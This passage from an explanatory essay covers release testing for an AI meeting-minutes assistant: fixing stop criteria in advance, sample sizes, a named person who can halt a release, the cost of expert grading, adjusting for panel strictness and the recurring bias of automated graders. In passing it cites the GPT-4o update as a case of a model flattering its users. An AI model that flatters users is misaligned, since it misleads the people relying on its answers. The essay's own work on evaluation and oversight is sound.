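Users should judge how easy the minutes were to correct, and experts should look for errors, which requires knowing what was said in the meeting. If the minutes leave out that two people objected to the venue, an expert who reads only the minutes can't know this, but somebody who attended the meeting or an expert with the recording would.

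### What to settle before launch

Before it sees any results, the company should decide which ones would stop a release, so that nobody sets the limits to suit a result they prefer. It might decide that the new version's corrected pass rate must not be more than three points below the old one's, and that users must not take longer to produce meeting minutes they are willing to send. It should also choose the main outcome, the rubric, and the versions of the assistant and the judge in advance.

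The smaller the difference that matters, the more sessions a trial needs. By a standard calculation, a trial needs about 350 sessions with each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 60% to 70%, but only about 80 sessions with each for a rise from 60% to 80%. Small tests can easily mislead. Arawjo repeatedly drew 20 test cases from a set of 120 and picked whichever of eight prompts scored highest on them. The pick was suboptimal 43% of the time.

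Finally, the company should name a person who may stop a release on qualitative grounds, as OpenAI committed to doing in principle after its GPT-4o update. This person's targets should not include the launch date or the number of daily users. One confirmed transcript of a forbidden failure, such as minutes going to the wrong company, should be enough to stop the release immediately.

Vaguer warnings are harder to handle. If every tester could block a release because it felt slightly off, they might hold up good products indefinitely over personal taste. A reasonable compromise would be a fixed delay of a few days, in which the testers would have to produce examples of what bothers them and the company would write a test for the problem and run it on both versions. With GPT-4o, a few days might well have been enough to go from the testers' unease to a test that measured flattery.

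### Cost, delay and repeatability

*EuroExec* (2026), which had experts evaluate models on executive decisions, considers human evaluation the best method for open-ended tasks. But it notes that this method is expensive, that another group of experts would produce different numbers, and that extending the results to newer models becomes impractical once the original experts have moved on. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds that people are too slow for evaluations that must run continuously during a model's training.

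The corrected estimator reduces the expert time needed, provided the grader is good. If an expert needs half an hour per output, grading 100 takes 50 hours. With the better grader and power tuning, those 50 hours give about the precision of 193 hours of expert work, compared with only 76 hours with the poor grader. It may therefore be worth using the first few days of expert time to improve the grader, on outputs set aside for that purpose.

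Delay matters less if the trial doesn't have to finish before every release. A company could run automated checks on each version, have experts grade a small random sample, and run full trials only after major changes or on a fixed schedule. METR, for example, has proposed two large trials a year. The company could also release a new version to a small share of users while a trial is under way. Failure categories and tasks from a trial of an older version can still be used to test the next one, even if the success rates are out of date.

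To make panels comparable, a company can mix the same set of old outputs, unmarked, into each new panel's work. Suppose the first panel accepted 35 of 50 such outputs (70%) and a later, stricter panel accepts 28 of the same 50 (56%). If the later panel accepts 60% of a new assistant's outputs, the first panel would probably have accepted about 75% (60% × 70 ÷ 56). METR made the same adjustment for its strict maintainers, and here too 50 outputs give only a rough estimate of a panel's strictness.

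Automated graders are much more repeatable than human ones, but their biases also recur in every run. For a small update to a feature where mistakes do little harm, this bias may be an acceptable risk, and a full trial would probably cost more than it saved.
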